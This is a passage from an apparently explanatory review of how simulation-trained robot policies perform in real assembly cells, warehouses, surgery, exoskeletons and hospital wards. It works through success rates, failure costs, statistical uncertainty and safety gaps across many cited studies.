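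The starting position matters too. Tang and colleagues noticed that a policy with an 80% success rate does not have a one-in-five chance of failing everywhere. It nearly always succeeds from some positions and often fails from others. They therefore tested each policy from many simulated positions and fitted a statistical model that predicts the success rate μ at each position and the uncertainty σ of that prediction. They trained the policy further from positions where

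μ + 2σ

was highest, which directs training towards places where success is possible but uncertain. On the real arm, this raised the number of successes from 76 to 92 out of 100. Choosing the most reliable starting position before each attempt raised it to 97. The last step needs no further training, but it works only where the arm has room to choose how it approaches.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

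The experiments do not show that PACE, at 93.3%, is better than the policy that uses joint sensing alone, at 73%, because the robots did different jobs.

| Study | What the policy uses | Start of the trial | Clearance | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Fingertip force and a hand-set hole position | Part in gripper, above the hole | 0.02 mm | 75 of 80 |
| Bronars and colleagues | Joint positions and speeds | Peg touching the surface near the hole | 0.5–1.5 mm per side | 173 of 237 |
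| Lum and colleagues | Camera tracking of both parts | Peg on the table | 0.25 mm per side | 6 of 10 |
| Wang and colleagues, peg task | Two cameras and a force sensor | Peg in gripper | 0.1 mm per side | 29 of 30 |

Studies also define success differently. Lum and colleagues accepted a part within 1 cm of its final position, which would be far too loose for a connector that latches in the last half-millimetre. Bronars and colleagues had an operator judge whether the peg was seated, and counted any trial that reached 20 seconds as a failure.

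These choices can affect results more than switching methods does. When Wang and colleagues removed the cameras from PACE, it succeeded in fewer than 10% of simulated attempts. Bronars and colleagues' policy also has no camera but does much better, probably largely because each trial starts with the peg touching the surface near a looser hole. Results for a single method can also vary widely between tasks, as *A Balanced Data Diet* shows with nuts and gears.

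A shared test would make comparison easier. ManipulationNet, a benchmark for robot handling, sends teams pegs and boards made under the supervision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its insertion test has 20 holes with five shapes and four clearances. Ma and colleagues' system was the first to fill all 20 under rules that let a person report the state of the task but not control the insertion. Twenty successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 14%.

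### From laboratory trials to a production shift

Ma and colleagues trained a single policy only on a simulated hexagonal peg. In their best-known result, it succeeded in 152 of 160 real attempts (95.0%) at eight tasks it had not trained on, including USB plugs, mains plugs and gears. On three connectors from electric-vehicle battery circuits, it succeeded in 59 of 60. An operator set the target position for each new object by hand, and the part was already in the gripper. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the force sensor.

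At 60 insertions an hour, a 95% success rate means three failures an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. After each failure, the robot must recover automatically or a person must enter the cell. If a person needs two minutes to clear each failure, the arm stands idle for about 44 minutes of the shift, allowing for the insertions it misses while stopped. Chance alone makes the rate uncertain, because 152 successes in 160 attempts are compatible with about 12 to 46 failures per shift.

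Such a cell would complete 160 insertions in 2 hours and 40 minutes. That is too short to show the effects of wear, new batches of parts or drift in the hand-set position.

Automatic retries would reduce interventions. If half of the second attempts succeeded, 12 failures per shift would remain. But if a pin is bent, the second attempt will probably fail too, and pushing again may damage the socket. The results from *Refinery* suggest that the robot should retry from a different starting position.

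Failures also add up when a product needs several insertions. If each insertion succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, a robot would assemble a product with 20 connectors without help only 36% of the time. Tang and colleagues observed this effect on a real arm with three products that took four, seven and five steps. The arm completed 146 of 160 steps (91%), but only 19 of 30 whole assemblies without help. They say industry typically expects at least 95%, but they cite a web article about production yields, and the requirement will depend on the product.

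In Tang and colleagues' trials of 30 assemblies, the success rate was 63% without human help and 100% when they also counted assemblies in which an operator had corrected up to two failed steps. A manufacturer or robot supplier that quotes a success rate from a car plant or electronics line should also state who measured it, over how many operating hours, and how often somebody repositioned a part or restarted the robot, so that buyers can tell how much of the work the robot did.

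Interventions also affect safety because people have to enter the cell, often to reach for a part that the arm has just been pressing on. At 24 interventions per shift, with one shift a day and 250 working days a year, they would enter 6,000 times a year. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% would cut this to about 1,200. But a policy could achieve some of that improvement by pushing harder on parts that stick, so engineers need to record the peak force in every attempt, including failures, as well as the success rate.

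## Logistics: moving goods among people and other machines

Many of the assembly robots described above began each attempt with a known part already in the gripper. A warehouse robot has to pick up goods that nobody has modelled, drive through aisles that people use, and share crossings with other robots. For picking, the simulation errors that matter most are in the appearance, weight and flexibility of the goods. For driving, they are in what the sensors detect and how people move, and for coordinating a fleet, they are in how long each movement takes.

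### Picking unfamiliar goods

A large warehouse stocks too many products for developers to simulate each one. They can instead train a neural network to rate grasps on shapes that were not in its training data. The Dex-Net projects at the University of California, Berkeley, popularized this approach in the late 2010s.

One way to train a robot to grasp objects in simulation is to drop three-dimensional models into a virtual heap and render a depth image of it. Software then proposes many grasps and calculates from the geometry whether each would hold. A neural network learns to predict whether a grasp would hold from the depth image alone. On the real robot, the network scores possible grasps in the camera's depth image, and the arm tries the one with the highest score.

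For a gripper with two fingers, the calculation can use the friction cone. A grasp should hold if the line between the two contact points lies inside both cones, which means that it tilts from each surface's perpendicular by no more than

arctan μ

A grasp can tilt about 27 degrees from perpendicular to the surface before it slips if the friction coefficient is 0.5, but only about 17 degrees if it is 0.3. A grasp tilted by 20 degrees therefore counts as good in a simulation that uses 0.5, but slips on a dusty carton with a coefficient of 0.3.

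Depth images contain no colours or printed labels, so the simulator does not have to reproduce them. They also don't show weight, so a box of tissues and a box of printer paper of the same size look identical, although the paper may be ten times heavier.

Companies with many robots can train models on records of real picks instead of synthetic data. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) builds on a model trained on past production data to predict which picks will succeed. The paper reports tests on more than two million packages in work cells that resemble Amazon's. Production records include the effects of real weight, tape and plastic film, but only for the kinds of grasp that earlier robots tried. A company with a new gripper has no such records and may still need synthetic data.

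Picking from a mixed bin remains hard. *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* (2026) describes the robot system that came second in a 2025 picking competition. In ten laboratory rounds, the system retrieved an average of 68% of the objects. It confused black gloves with black T-shirts, misjudged transparent objects because the depth data was poor, and hit the bin when it reached for small things in the corners.

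Soft packaging causes other failures. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a robot had to move bags from a pile of 30 into boxes. It sometimes took several bags at once, dropped one outside the box or pushed one only partly in. The researchers removed each bag after an attempt, even a failed one. In production, the difficult bags would stay in the pile, so later attempts would probably be harder than in the test.

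The consequences of a failed pick depend on where the item ends up. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), which reports about 17,000 real attempts, notes that a robot can try again if the item stays undamaged in its container. An item on the floor may obstruct a neighbouring robot or need a person to remove it, and two items picked together cause errors in later steps. A simulation that counts only successful picks does not distinguish between these failures, although only some of them bring people into the robots' workspace.

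Small failure rates add up over an order, as they do in assembly. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) tested a robot that stocks supermarket shelves with about ten items per task. It handled more than 98% of 724 items correctly but fully completed only 61 of 70 tasks. Eight of the other nine were partly complete. In the ninth, the robot lost sight of a printed marker it used for navigation, and a person had to step in.

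### Moving containers in Erlangen

Containers of known sizes are much easier to handle than a mixed bin. In the trial at Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, a wheeled humanoid took containers from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and set them down for workers to collect. Humanoid (2026), the British company that built the robot, first rehearsed the job on a "physical twin", presumably a real mock-up, and then spent two weeks in the factory. According to Siemens, the company used NVIDIA's Isaac Sim for simulation and Isaac Lab for training.

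Both companies report 60 container moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%. At that pace, the robot makes 480 moves in an eight-hour shift, of which up to 48 could fail, or up to one every ten minutes. If the 60 moves an hour include only successful ones, the robot would attempt up to about 533 moves per shift, and up to 53 could fail.

Uptime normally means the time a machine is available for work, which can include pauses and help from people. Verdict reported "more than eight hours of continuous operation", but Humanoid claims only more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous work. The robot makes 30 moves in half an hour. At a success rate of exactly 90%, it would have only a 4% chance of completing them all without a failure. Either the robot did considerably better than 90%, or it failed during the half-hour and recovered by itself.

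Humanoid reports separate overall and autonomous success rates, which suggests that people helped with some moves. Neither company's announcement gives the number of attempts or interventions, or the types of failure. Both also omit dropped containers, protective stops, and contacts or near misses with people. Without a simulated success rate for the same job, readers can't calculate the gap between simulated and factory performance. The trial is evidence that such a robot can do useful work in a real factory, but not that it can do so safely.

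### Predicting whether a part will cross a gap

*A study on the predictive capabilities of digital twins for object transfers* (Klein and Furmans, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested a digital twin's predictions much more thoroughly. It used a mobile robot that carries used starter motors between stations in a demonstration plant for remanufacturing, the restoration of used products. When the robot docks at a station, conveyor belts on the robot and the station pass the motor across without a tray. The motor can get stuck in the gap between the belts, depending on its shape, how it lies and how accurately the robot has docked.

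The researchers scanned 37 motors, all different, and built copies of them in Isaac Sim. They then ran the experiment in four stages:

1. They made 200 real transfers with four of the motors, of which 135 succeeded, and measured the docking error each time.
2. They replayed these transfers in simulation with 79 different settings, 30 times each, and kept the setting that fitted best.
3. They simulated all 37 motors in 924 starting positions each, with 50 repetitions and varying docking errors, which came to about 1.7 million transfers.
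4. They selected the best and worst predicted starting position for each motor and tried both 20 times in the real plant.

After calibration, the twin correctly predicted about 76% of the 200 real outcomes, a modest improvement on the 67.5% it would have scored by always predicting success. The researchers had chosen settings that made false predictions of success less likely, because those errors leave a motor stuck.

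In the final test, the real success rate differed significantly from the predicted one for 12 of the 37 best positions and 17 of the 37 worst. If the twin had been accurate, chance would have produced only about 4 such differences in the 74 comparisons. The other 45 predictions may also have been inexact, because with 20 real transfers per position, two could fail at a position the twin rated at 100% without the difference counting as significant.

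The twin predicted success rates near 100% for most of the best positions, so its errors there were usually overestimates. The same selection effect makes the best of many simulated policies look better than it is. Klein and Furmans reduced this effect by preferring positions whose neighbours also did well, which also means the motor does not have to lie at exactly the right angle.

The researchers name several causes of the errors. The simulated motors had evenly spread weight, but real ones are heavier in some places, so they touched the belts at different points. An elastic part on one motor and a cable tie on another became rigid in the scanned models. For three motors, the physics engine sometimes threw the simulated part into the air as it entered the gap. The researchers could not determine how much each cause contributed. In a plant where 12 of 37 kinds of part behave differently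 from the prediction, it would be sensible to test a few real transfers of each new part, because somebody has to reach between two conveyors whenever a part gets stuck.

### Driving in shared aisles

Mobile warehouse robots usually follow a map and avoid obstacles with hand-written rules. Developers have begun to replace these rules with policies that steer from camera images. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) compares three such policies with the existing navigation software of the iw.hub, a low transport robot made by Idealworks. The researchers work for Idealworks and for NVIDIA, which supplied the training software.

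They built a digital twin of Idealworks's test hall and ran the policies on the same routes in both places. All three policies had learned in simulation, but with different data. The first had trained only in NVIDIA's simulated buildings, and the second had further training in the twin of the hall. The third also had photorealistic versions of the images from the twin, which an AI model called Cosmos generated. The most revealing route wound between parked robots and trolleys, with about 30 real runs per policy:

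| Software | Success in the twin | Real success | Collisions per real run | Protective stops per real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in other simulated buildings | 51.3% | 6.7% | 0.28 | 20.6 |
| Trained in the twin | 72.0% | 54.8% | 0 | 1.7 |
| Trained in the twin with photorealistic images | 71.0% | 83.3% | 0.24 | 4.4 |
| Existing navigation software | not tested | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The second and third policies performed practically equally in the twin, but their success rates in the hall differed by 28.5 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit of photorealistic images could not show up in the twin because both policies were tested there on ordinary simulated images.

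The third policy had a higher success rate than the second but was less safe. The second policy hit nothing on this route, while the third averaged one collision every four runs. That figure may include several impacts in one run, because a collision was supposed to end the run as a failure, and only 17% of runs failed. The third policy also caused more than twice as many protective stops, which a separate laser scanner triggers when something gets too close. Each stop means the policy had steered the robot somewhere it should not have gone.

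On another route, where other robots crossed the path, the third policy took an average of 6.2 seconds to slow down or turn after a robot entered its path, compared with about 3 seconds for the other systems. Some of this delay may be harmless if the other robot is still far away. None of the obstacles were people, but someone walking at 1.2 m/s would cover more than 7 metres in 6.2 seconds. The twin had no moving obstacles, so it could not predict any of these results, and simulated pedestrians would have had the weaknesses already described.

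At a blind corner, the policy also has little time to respond to what the camera shows. Running on the robot's computer, it issued 5 to 8 commands a second, while the existing software issued 15 to 20. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s therefore travels 19 to 30 cm between commands under the policy, compared with 8 to 10 cm under the existing software. If a person steps out from behind a rack, the distance travelled before the next command adds to the robot's braking distance.

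Real floors and passages also differ from their simulated versions. When Chua and colleagues tested navigation in a university building, carpet and small changes in floor height stopped a small wheeled robot. In tight passages between desks, the planner on the larger, four-legged Spot rejected turns with as little as 20 mm of clearance. A robot that stops like this in a warehouse can block an aisle for everyone behind it.

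### Testing a layout or traffic rule

A fleet twin usually contains much less physics than the twin of a single robot. Most twins in production logistics are discrete-event simulations, according to a review that Klein and Furmans cite. These simulations jump from one event, such as a robot arriving at a workstation, to the next without calculating forces. Engineers enter speeds and braking rates as inputs.

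To test a layout, engineers draw the racks, aisles and workstations in a simulator and load a list of orders. A scheduler assigns the orders to robots, and a planner finds routes that keep them apart. The simulation counts how many tasks the fleet completes per hour and shows where robots queue. Engineers then change the layout or a traffic rule, for example by making an aisle one-way, and run the same orders again.

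Automatic searches for better layouts take many such runs. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) reports that earlier methods needed 25,000 simulations, which took an average of 25 hours on 64 processor cores. Its own method first estimates where traffic will concentrate by planning each trip separately. It found layouts with at least as high a simulated throughput in 19 minutes on a single core.

*AI-Driven Digital Twin Framework for Warehouse Logistics Automation Optimization* (2026) trained a program to decide where to store 500 products in a simulated warehouse. Simulated output rose 35%, from 23.4 to 31.6 orders an hour. A warehouse manager can expect a similar gain only if the real vehicles match the speeds and accelerations assumed in the simulation.

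Many fleet planners divide the floor into squares and let every robot move one square per time step, as if turning, braking and waiting for messages took no time. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) ran such plans in a more detailed simulation and found that they can substantially underestimate how long the work takes. Agreement between a plan and a simulation proves little if both make the same assumption. In *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), the plan and the simulation agreed to within 0.5%, but the researchers had deliberately assumed that robots carry out every action perfectly.

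### How one robot's delay reaches the fleet

Suppose a traffic controller lets only one robot at a time use a crossing. It reserves the crossing from the moment a robot can no longer stop in front of it until the robot reports that it has left. With speed v and braking rate a, the reservation lasts

T = v / (2a) + (robot length + crossing width) / v + message delay

In the simulation, robots drive at 1.5 m/s and brake at 1.5 m/s². The robot and the crossing together measure 4.5 metres, and messages take 0.5 seconds, so T is 4 seconds. Fully loaded real robots brake at only 0.75 m/s², and messages take 0.8 seconds, which raises T to 4.8 seconds.

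An extra 0.8 seconds seems harmless. But if a robot arrives every 5 seconds on average, at random moments, the crossing is in use for 80% of the time in the simulation and 96% in reality. If ρ is this share, the average wait is

W = ρT / (2(1 − ρ))

The wait rises from 8 seconds to about 58. If T exceeded 5 seconds, the queue would keep growing until it blocked the next crossing too. A controller that spaces the robots more evenly would shorten the waits, but it could not prevent that growth.

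That calculation assumes that the controller uses the real braking rate. If it uses the simulated rate, it will calculate a stopping distance of 0.75 metres when the robot needs 1.5. A robot signalled to stop at the last moment would then end up as much as 0.75 metres inside the crossing, where another robot may be passing. The error in the simulated braking rate can therefore cause either congestion or a collision.

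*From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) describes how one robot's delay can spread to others, because each robot may have to wait for others to leave shared places before it can continue. Many planners record these dependencies and release a robot only when the one ahead has reported leaving the shared place. If a report gets lost, the robots behind stop, which is safe as long as nobody restarts them without looking. People and manually driven forklifts don't send these reports, so this protection works only between robots.

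Engineers can add random breakdowns and delays to the twin, as the warehouse simulator in *It Takes Two to Tango* (2026) allows. They can also make the robots' plans allow for more uncertainty. In a physics simulation, *WinkTPG* (2025) found that this made execution more reliable but noticeably slower. The system also worked on real mobile robots, although a motion-capture system gave them their exact positions, and a warehouse is unlikely to have one. More detailed planning models generally reduce the time robots actually take to do the work, but they can need too much computation to be practical for large fleets, according to *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (2025).

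### Checking a fleet's predicted output

An improvement found in simulation can carry over to a real fleet. In *SOAR*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with Geekplus, a Chinese maker of warehouse robots, to train a policy that decides which robot fetches which shelf. The robots bring whole shelves to workstations, where people pick out the goods. In simulations based on 31 days of records from a Geekplus warehouse, the policy finished the work 7.5% sooner than the best competing method. The researchers then used it in a real warehouse and report significant improvements there too.

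This suggests that a simulation can be used to pick the better of two policies, but not that it predicts hourly output accurately. Even a close match between simulated and real output would be weak evidence that the simulation models driving well. If other shelves are already waiting when the picker finishes with one, each robot can be several seconds late without changing the hourly total. Hourly output also doesn't measure collisions.

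Travel times are a more direct check on the driving. Abi Hana and colleagues tested three policies on an empty floor. The robot took 9 to 11 seconds to reach its goal in the twin, including an allowance for failed runs, and 27 to 41 seconds in the real hall, where it succeeded every time. An engineer who planned a fleet from the simulated times would overestimate the number of trips each robot could make by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.4. In a narrow aisle the times were closer, and the policy trained with photorealistic images was slightly faster in the hall (13.5 seconds) than in the twin (15.9 seconds), so no single correction factor would fit both routes. Timing a few dozen real trips, with and without a load, before choosing the number of robots would reveal such errors at very little cost.

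## Healthcare: soft tissue, patients and hospital wards

In a factory, engineers can measure the parts, discard any that a robot damages, and fence people off from the machine. Hospitals allow much less of this. Surgical robots touch tissue that differs from one patient to the next. Exoskeletons and other assistive robots hold a person who moves independently and reacts to them. Robots that carry supplies around a ward are not meant to touch anyone, but they share corridors with people who may be too ill to step aside.

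Errors that a factory can tolerate may injure a patient. An assembly arm that puts a peg down 2 mm off target hits the rim and tries again, but a surgical robot that closes a clip 2 mm off target may leave a blood vessel partly open or pinch a neighbouring duct, and removing the clip does not repair the tissue. Robots that have to touch patients also cannot be fenced off from them, and stopping is less safe than on a factory floor. A surgical arm that freezes may still be pulling on an organ, and a person whose exoskeleton cuts out in mid-step may fall.

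### Simulating soft tissue

Most robot simulators treat objects as rigid, which would be useless for a liver. The finite element method is the standard way to calculate how soft material deforms. Engineers take an organ's shape from a scan and divide it into thousands of small tetrahedra joined at their corners. When a gripper pulls on one corner, the tetrahedra around it stretch. The software calculates how strongly each one pulls back, adds up the forces at every corner, and moves the corners according to

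M a = f_ext − f_int(x) − D v

Here x, v and a are the positions, velocities and accelerations of all the corners, and M is their mass. f_ext is the external force, which includes the gripper's pull, f_int is the elastic force of the stretched tissue, and D is the damping.

For a strip of tissue that stretches evenly and has constant stiffness, the elastic force is simply

F = E A ΔL / L

where E is the material's stiffness, A the strip's cross-section, L its length and ΔL the stretch. Suppose a robot pulls a strip 50 mm long, with a cross-section of 40 mm², by 10 mm. If E is 50 kilopascals, this takes 0.4 newtons. In a patient whose tissue is three times as stiff, the same movement takes 1.2 newtons. If the tissue tears at 1 newton, a policy that repeats the movement it learned in simulation will tear it, even though the gripper is exactly where it should be.

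Finite element models use tissue properties that laboratories can measure, but the calculation is slow because the forces at all the corners depend on each other. Cutting is harder to simulate because the software has to split tetrahedra along the cut, and the thin slivers that remain can make the simulation unstable.

Position-based dynamics, a method common in computer games, is faster. The software lets every point move freely for one time step, then shifts the points to satisfy simple rules, such as keeping two neighbours at their original distance. Suppose two points that should be 10 mm apart have drifted to 14 mm, and each round of corrections removes half of the error. The error that remains after n rounds is

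4 mm × 0.5ⁿ

or 2 mm after one round and 0.25 mm after four. The tissue seems stiffer just because the computer did more rounds, so its stiffness does not correspond to anything a surgeon could measure. A later version of the method, called XPBD, largely removes this dependence.

Particle methods represent tissue or blood as small masses that push and pull on their neighbours. They suit cutting and bleeding because there is no mesh to split, but realistic results can require a very large number of particles.

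Whichever method engineers choose, they need values that are hard to obtain. An ordinary scan shows an organ's shape but not its stiffness, which depends on the patient's age and disease, and on how fast and in which direction the robot pulls. Scar tissue from an earlier operation may attach an organ to its neighbours without anyone noticing until the surgeon lifts it. Within seconds, bleeding can hide the instruments from the camera and make surfaces slippery. The rate of bleeding depends on the vessel and on the patient's blood pressure and clotting. Developers can use domain randomisation to vary stiffness and friction, but they have to choose the ranges without having measured the patient who will have the operation.

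### Surgical policies trained in simulation

One of the best-documented transfers to a surgical task did not simulate tissue. In open surgery, the surgeon often holds tissue out of the way with a metal retractor, which an assistant then takes over. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to do the assistant's part. Their simulation contains a rigid retractor and a springy hand that gives way if the gripper pushes against it. A coloured shape takes the place of the tissue and hides the retractor's hook.

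A program that had access to the exact position of everything in the scene generated 500 demonstrations, plus 1,000 in which it recovered from a disturbance. The researchers fine-tuned Pi 0, a vision-language-action model, on these, without any human demonstrations of the task. Separate software blacks out everything in the camera images except the retractor, including the surrounding drapes, hands and tissue, before the images reach the model.

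Two surgeons then positioned a retractor in 50 different ways in a phantom, an artificial model of a patient's abdomen, and the robot arm had one attempt at each position. It grasped the retractor in 45 attempts (90%), and in 39 (78%) it also kept the tissue properly exposed after the surgeon let go. In the other six grasps, it held on to the retractor but disturbed the exposure. With only 50 attempts, the true rate of keeping the tissue exposed could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%.

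Wang and colleagues also tested versions of the policy with one element missing, each in 50 simulated and 50 real attempts:

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Median tip movement in simulation | Grasped on the real arm | Exposure preserved on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94% | 6.7 mm | 90% | 78% |
| No masking of the images | 88% | 6.2 mm | 22% | 12% |
| No recovery demonstrations | 80% | 7.1 mm | 78% | 34% |
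| No smoothing of the path | 86% | 7.3 mm | 54% | 42% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 5.5 mm | 68% | 36% |

The worst failure barely showed in simulation. Without the mask, the grasp rate fell by 6 percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the real arm, presumably because the policy had learned to rely on surroundings that look different in reality.

The version without a straight final approach is more worrying for patients. When it grasped the retractor in simulation, it typically moved the tip slightly less than the complete version did, but on the real arm it preserved the exposure less than half as often. In 14 of its 16 misses on the real arm, the arm touched something too early. The real retractor may have moved further than the simulated one, and the simulator had no tissue, so it could not show whether a given movement mattered.

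The complete version also handled two retractors not used in its training. It preserved the exposure in 64% of attempts with one that had a similar flat shaft and in 50% with one that had a round handle. The robot has no separate software to check for collisions during the approach. Wang and colleagues propose testing next on biological tissue or animal models.

Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) have tested a simulation-trained policy on a live animal. The policy learned through reinforcement learning in SurRoL, a simulator developed by CUHK and Johns Hopkins University, and then controlled a surgical robot without further training. The robot held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. Pretrained vision models interpreted the endoscope images and estimated depth, so training in simulation accounts for only part of the result. CUHK's announcement does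 not give the number of attempts, failures or complications.

MedTech Spectrum called this work a "clinical validation of autonomous surgery", although the study involved an animal and "clinical" normally refers to studies involving patients. The paper behind both accounts, *Surgical Embodied Intelligence for Generalized Task Autonomy in Laparoscopic Robot-assisted Surgery*, appeared in *Science Robotics*.

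Most of the other evidence comes from demonstrations. In *Diffusion Stabilizer Policy for Automated Surgical Robot Manipulations* (2025), policies trained in simulation completed six tasks on a real surgical robot. The researchers write that safety protocols and limited access to the robot prevented large-scale quantitative testing. The demonstration shows that transfer is possible, but not how often it fails, which a hospital would need to know.

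### Surgical systems that learned from real operations

Some of the best-known results in autonomous surgery used little simulation. In 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical presented SRT-H, a system that carried out the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal. It learned by imitation from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on tissue from 34 pigs. One neural network selects the next step and another turns it into movements.

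These recordings contain the tissue's real stiffness and slipperiness, so nobody had to model either. However, they come from organs outside the body, the only kind SRT-H has operated on. ZME Science points out that working on these avoids bleeding, breathing, unexpected anatomy and fogged lenses. The robot's wrist cameras were also too bulky for the narrow ports used in keyhole surgery, and people still had to change its instruments. According to the same article, John McGrath, who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, thinks clinical use is still years away.

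*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a later system that was tested on live animals and also did not learn its task in simulation. Surgeons operated on rabbits with instruments that recorded their movements, and a policy learned part of an appendix operation from the recordings. The researchers then ran the policy once on each of four other live rabbits, using an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts tissue with an electric current. A surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to select the next phase, and could take back control at any time.

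In the fourth rabbit, the left arm started in an awkward position, and the software that guards the joint limits stopped it before the policy could act. Even if the other three runs had all gone perfectly, they would not rule out a complication rate as high as 63%.

Developers can also train a simulator on recordings of real operations. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) presents one that predicts what a surgical robot's camera would show, so developers can compare policies without running the robot. Its training data includes about 13 hours of work on a suture practice pad and about 18 hours of gallbladder surgery on pig organs. The practice-pad recordings include failures, but the gallbladder recordings contain only successes and recoveries from mistakes. A simulator trained on no failed gallbladder operations may predict a good outcome for a policy that would tear the tissue.

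None of these experiments involved a human patient, so they are not clinical evidence that any of these systems can operate safely on people.

### Exoskeletons and the people inside them

A hip exoskeleton is a motorised frame that pushes the wearer's thighs forwards and backwards to make walking easier. Engineers have often tuned these devices by measuring how much energy the wearer uses at each setting while walking on a treadmill. Simulation can replace much of this work with tests on a virtual wearer, a skeleton moved by simulated muscles.

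*Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) describes one way to do this. The virtual wearer first learns to walk like people in recordings while using little energy. In simplified form, its reward is

reward = w₁ × (similarity to recorded walking) − w₂ × (energy used)

where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. The researchers then add the exoskeleton, lower w₁ and raise w₂, which allows the virtual wearer to change its gait to benefit from the help. Finally, another network learns to choose the motor torques from only those readings that the real device's sensors can provide.

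*Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known result. A controller trained in simulation reduced the energy people used by 24.3% for walking, 13.1% for running and 15.4% for climbing stairs. The same controller handled all three activities on a real hip exoskeleton. These figures are for able-bodied people. Senior author Hao Su said in a University of Michigan account that tests with older adults and people with conditions such as cerebral palsy were at an early stage. Su co-founded a company that develops exoskeletons, and NC State, his university at the time, disclosed his financial interest in it.

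Ten other researchers, including Collins and De Groote, dispute the result in *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*. They note that the policy was trained on a small dataset from one person, and that the reported savings are larger than those of any earlier device. Their critique is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The *Nature* paper has been, but reviewers do not normally repeat the measurements. An independent group could help settle the dispute by testing the same controller on new subjects.

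Later studies support the more modest claim that a controller trained in simulation can help healthy people walk. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026), eight healthy adults walked on a treadmill at one speed after ten minutes of practice. The controller cut their energy use by 18.3% compared with wearing the same device unpowered. Another controller on the same hardware cut it by 19.7%, and the study detected no difference between the two. Both had reached the device's torque limit, which may explain why they performed alike.

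The comparison with an unpowered device matters because the device itself makes walking harder. If wearing it raises energy use by a fraction p, and switching it on then saves a fraction s, the net saving compared with wearing nothing is

1 − (1 + p)(1 − s)

With s at 18.3%, a device that adds 15% to the effort of walking leaves a net saving of 6%. One that adds more than about 22% would make walking harder than it is without the device. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) reports that its controller, also trained entirely in simulation and used without calibration for each wearer, more than offset the burden of the device. Percentages from different exoskeleton studies are comparable only if they are measured against the same baseline.

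The treadmill study with eight adults also shows how a simulation can overstate the force that a body can tolerate. Its simulation attached the device rigidly to the virtual wearer and allowed up to 18 newton-metres of torque. On real people, straps slip and flesh compresses. The researchers limited the torque to 12 newton-metres to keep the device comfortable and stop it from wobbling. If the thigh strap sits 0.3 metres below the hip joint, this lowers the maximum push on the leg from 60 to 40 newtons. They also added a 40-millisecond delay to the simulated sensor readings, which allowed the trained policy to run on a small, inexpensive computer.

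Another difficulty is that wearers change how they walk. The earlier study *Simulating ideal assistive devices to reduce the metabolic cost of walking* assumed that people would keep the same gait when a device helped them, and left out long-term adaptation. Newer methods let the simulated wearer adapt, but a real wearer may adapt differently. *Staged Multi-Agent Training* reports that several simulated hip muscles became less active as training progressed, but says that this still has to be confirmed by measuring real muscles. According to *Springs vs. motors*, simulations of exoskeleton assistance have not always agreed with experiments.

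The people who most need help are also the hardest to simulate. Someone recovering from a stroke may have one weak leg, stiff muscles and poor balance, and no two patients walk alike. *Robust walking control of a lower limb rehabilitation exoskeleton* tested its controller only in simulation, on virtual patients with paralysis, muscle weakness or weakness on one side of the body. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation* reports that some earlier studies simulated impaired walking, while others tested simulation-trained controllers on healthy people.

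The energy savings are therefore not clinical evidence that patients benefit, and they do not measure safety. A healthy adult pushed at the wrong moment can usually recover with a quick step, but a patient with a weak leg might fall. A trial with patients would need to record stumbles, falls, pain and skin damage under the straps, as well as energy use.

### Robots on the ward

Ward robots do a similar job to mobile robots in warehouses, and developers train them similarly. According to NVIDIA, staff at Taichung Veterans General Hospital in Taiwan built a digital twin of a nursing station and its wards, where a robot called Nurabot could practise navigating before it was tested in the real corridors. Foxconn and Kawasaki Heavy Industries built the robot, which delivers medication, specimens and wound-care kits.

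The published figures for this project are company claims. The IoT M2M Council's *Nvidia and Foxconn deploy AI across Taiwan's hospitals* credits simulation with cutting deployment time by 40% and enabling "98% navigation accuracy". It also reports that Nurabot completed field validation at Taichung and is moving into other hospitals and long-term care. Foxconn says the robot can "potentially" reduce nurses' workload by 30%, as Tech Critter reported. This is a forecast, and measuring the actual saving would require recording nurses' working time with and without the robot, including time spent loading it and helping it when it gets stuck.

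The 98% navigation figure could be the share of trips that end at the right place, in which case a robot that makes 50 trips a day fails about once a day. It could also be the share of position estimates that are close enough, which would not show how many trips succeed. Neither would measure how often the robot bumps into somebody or blocks a door. Even a success rate measured in the twin would leave much unknown, as the warehouse tests by Abi Hana and colleagues showed.

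Hospital corridors also make it hard to keep a robot away from people. Suppose a bed parked against the wall takes up 1 metre of a corridor 2.4 metres wide, leaving 1.4 metres free. A robot 0.6 metres wide that stops whenever anything comes within half a metre of either side needs 1.6 metres, so it will stop beside every parked bed, perhaps in the way of staff running to an emergency. Engineers can shrink the protected zone and slow the robot down, but it then passes closer to patients.

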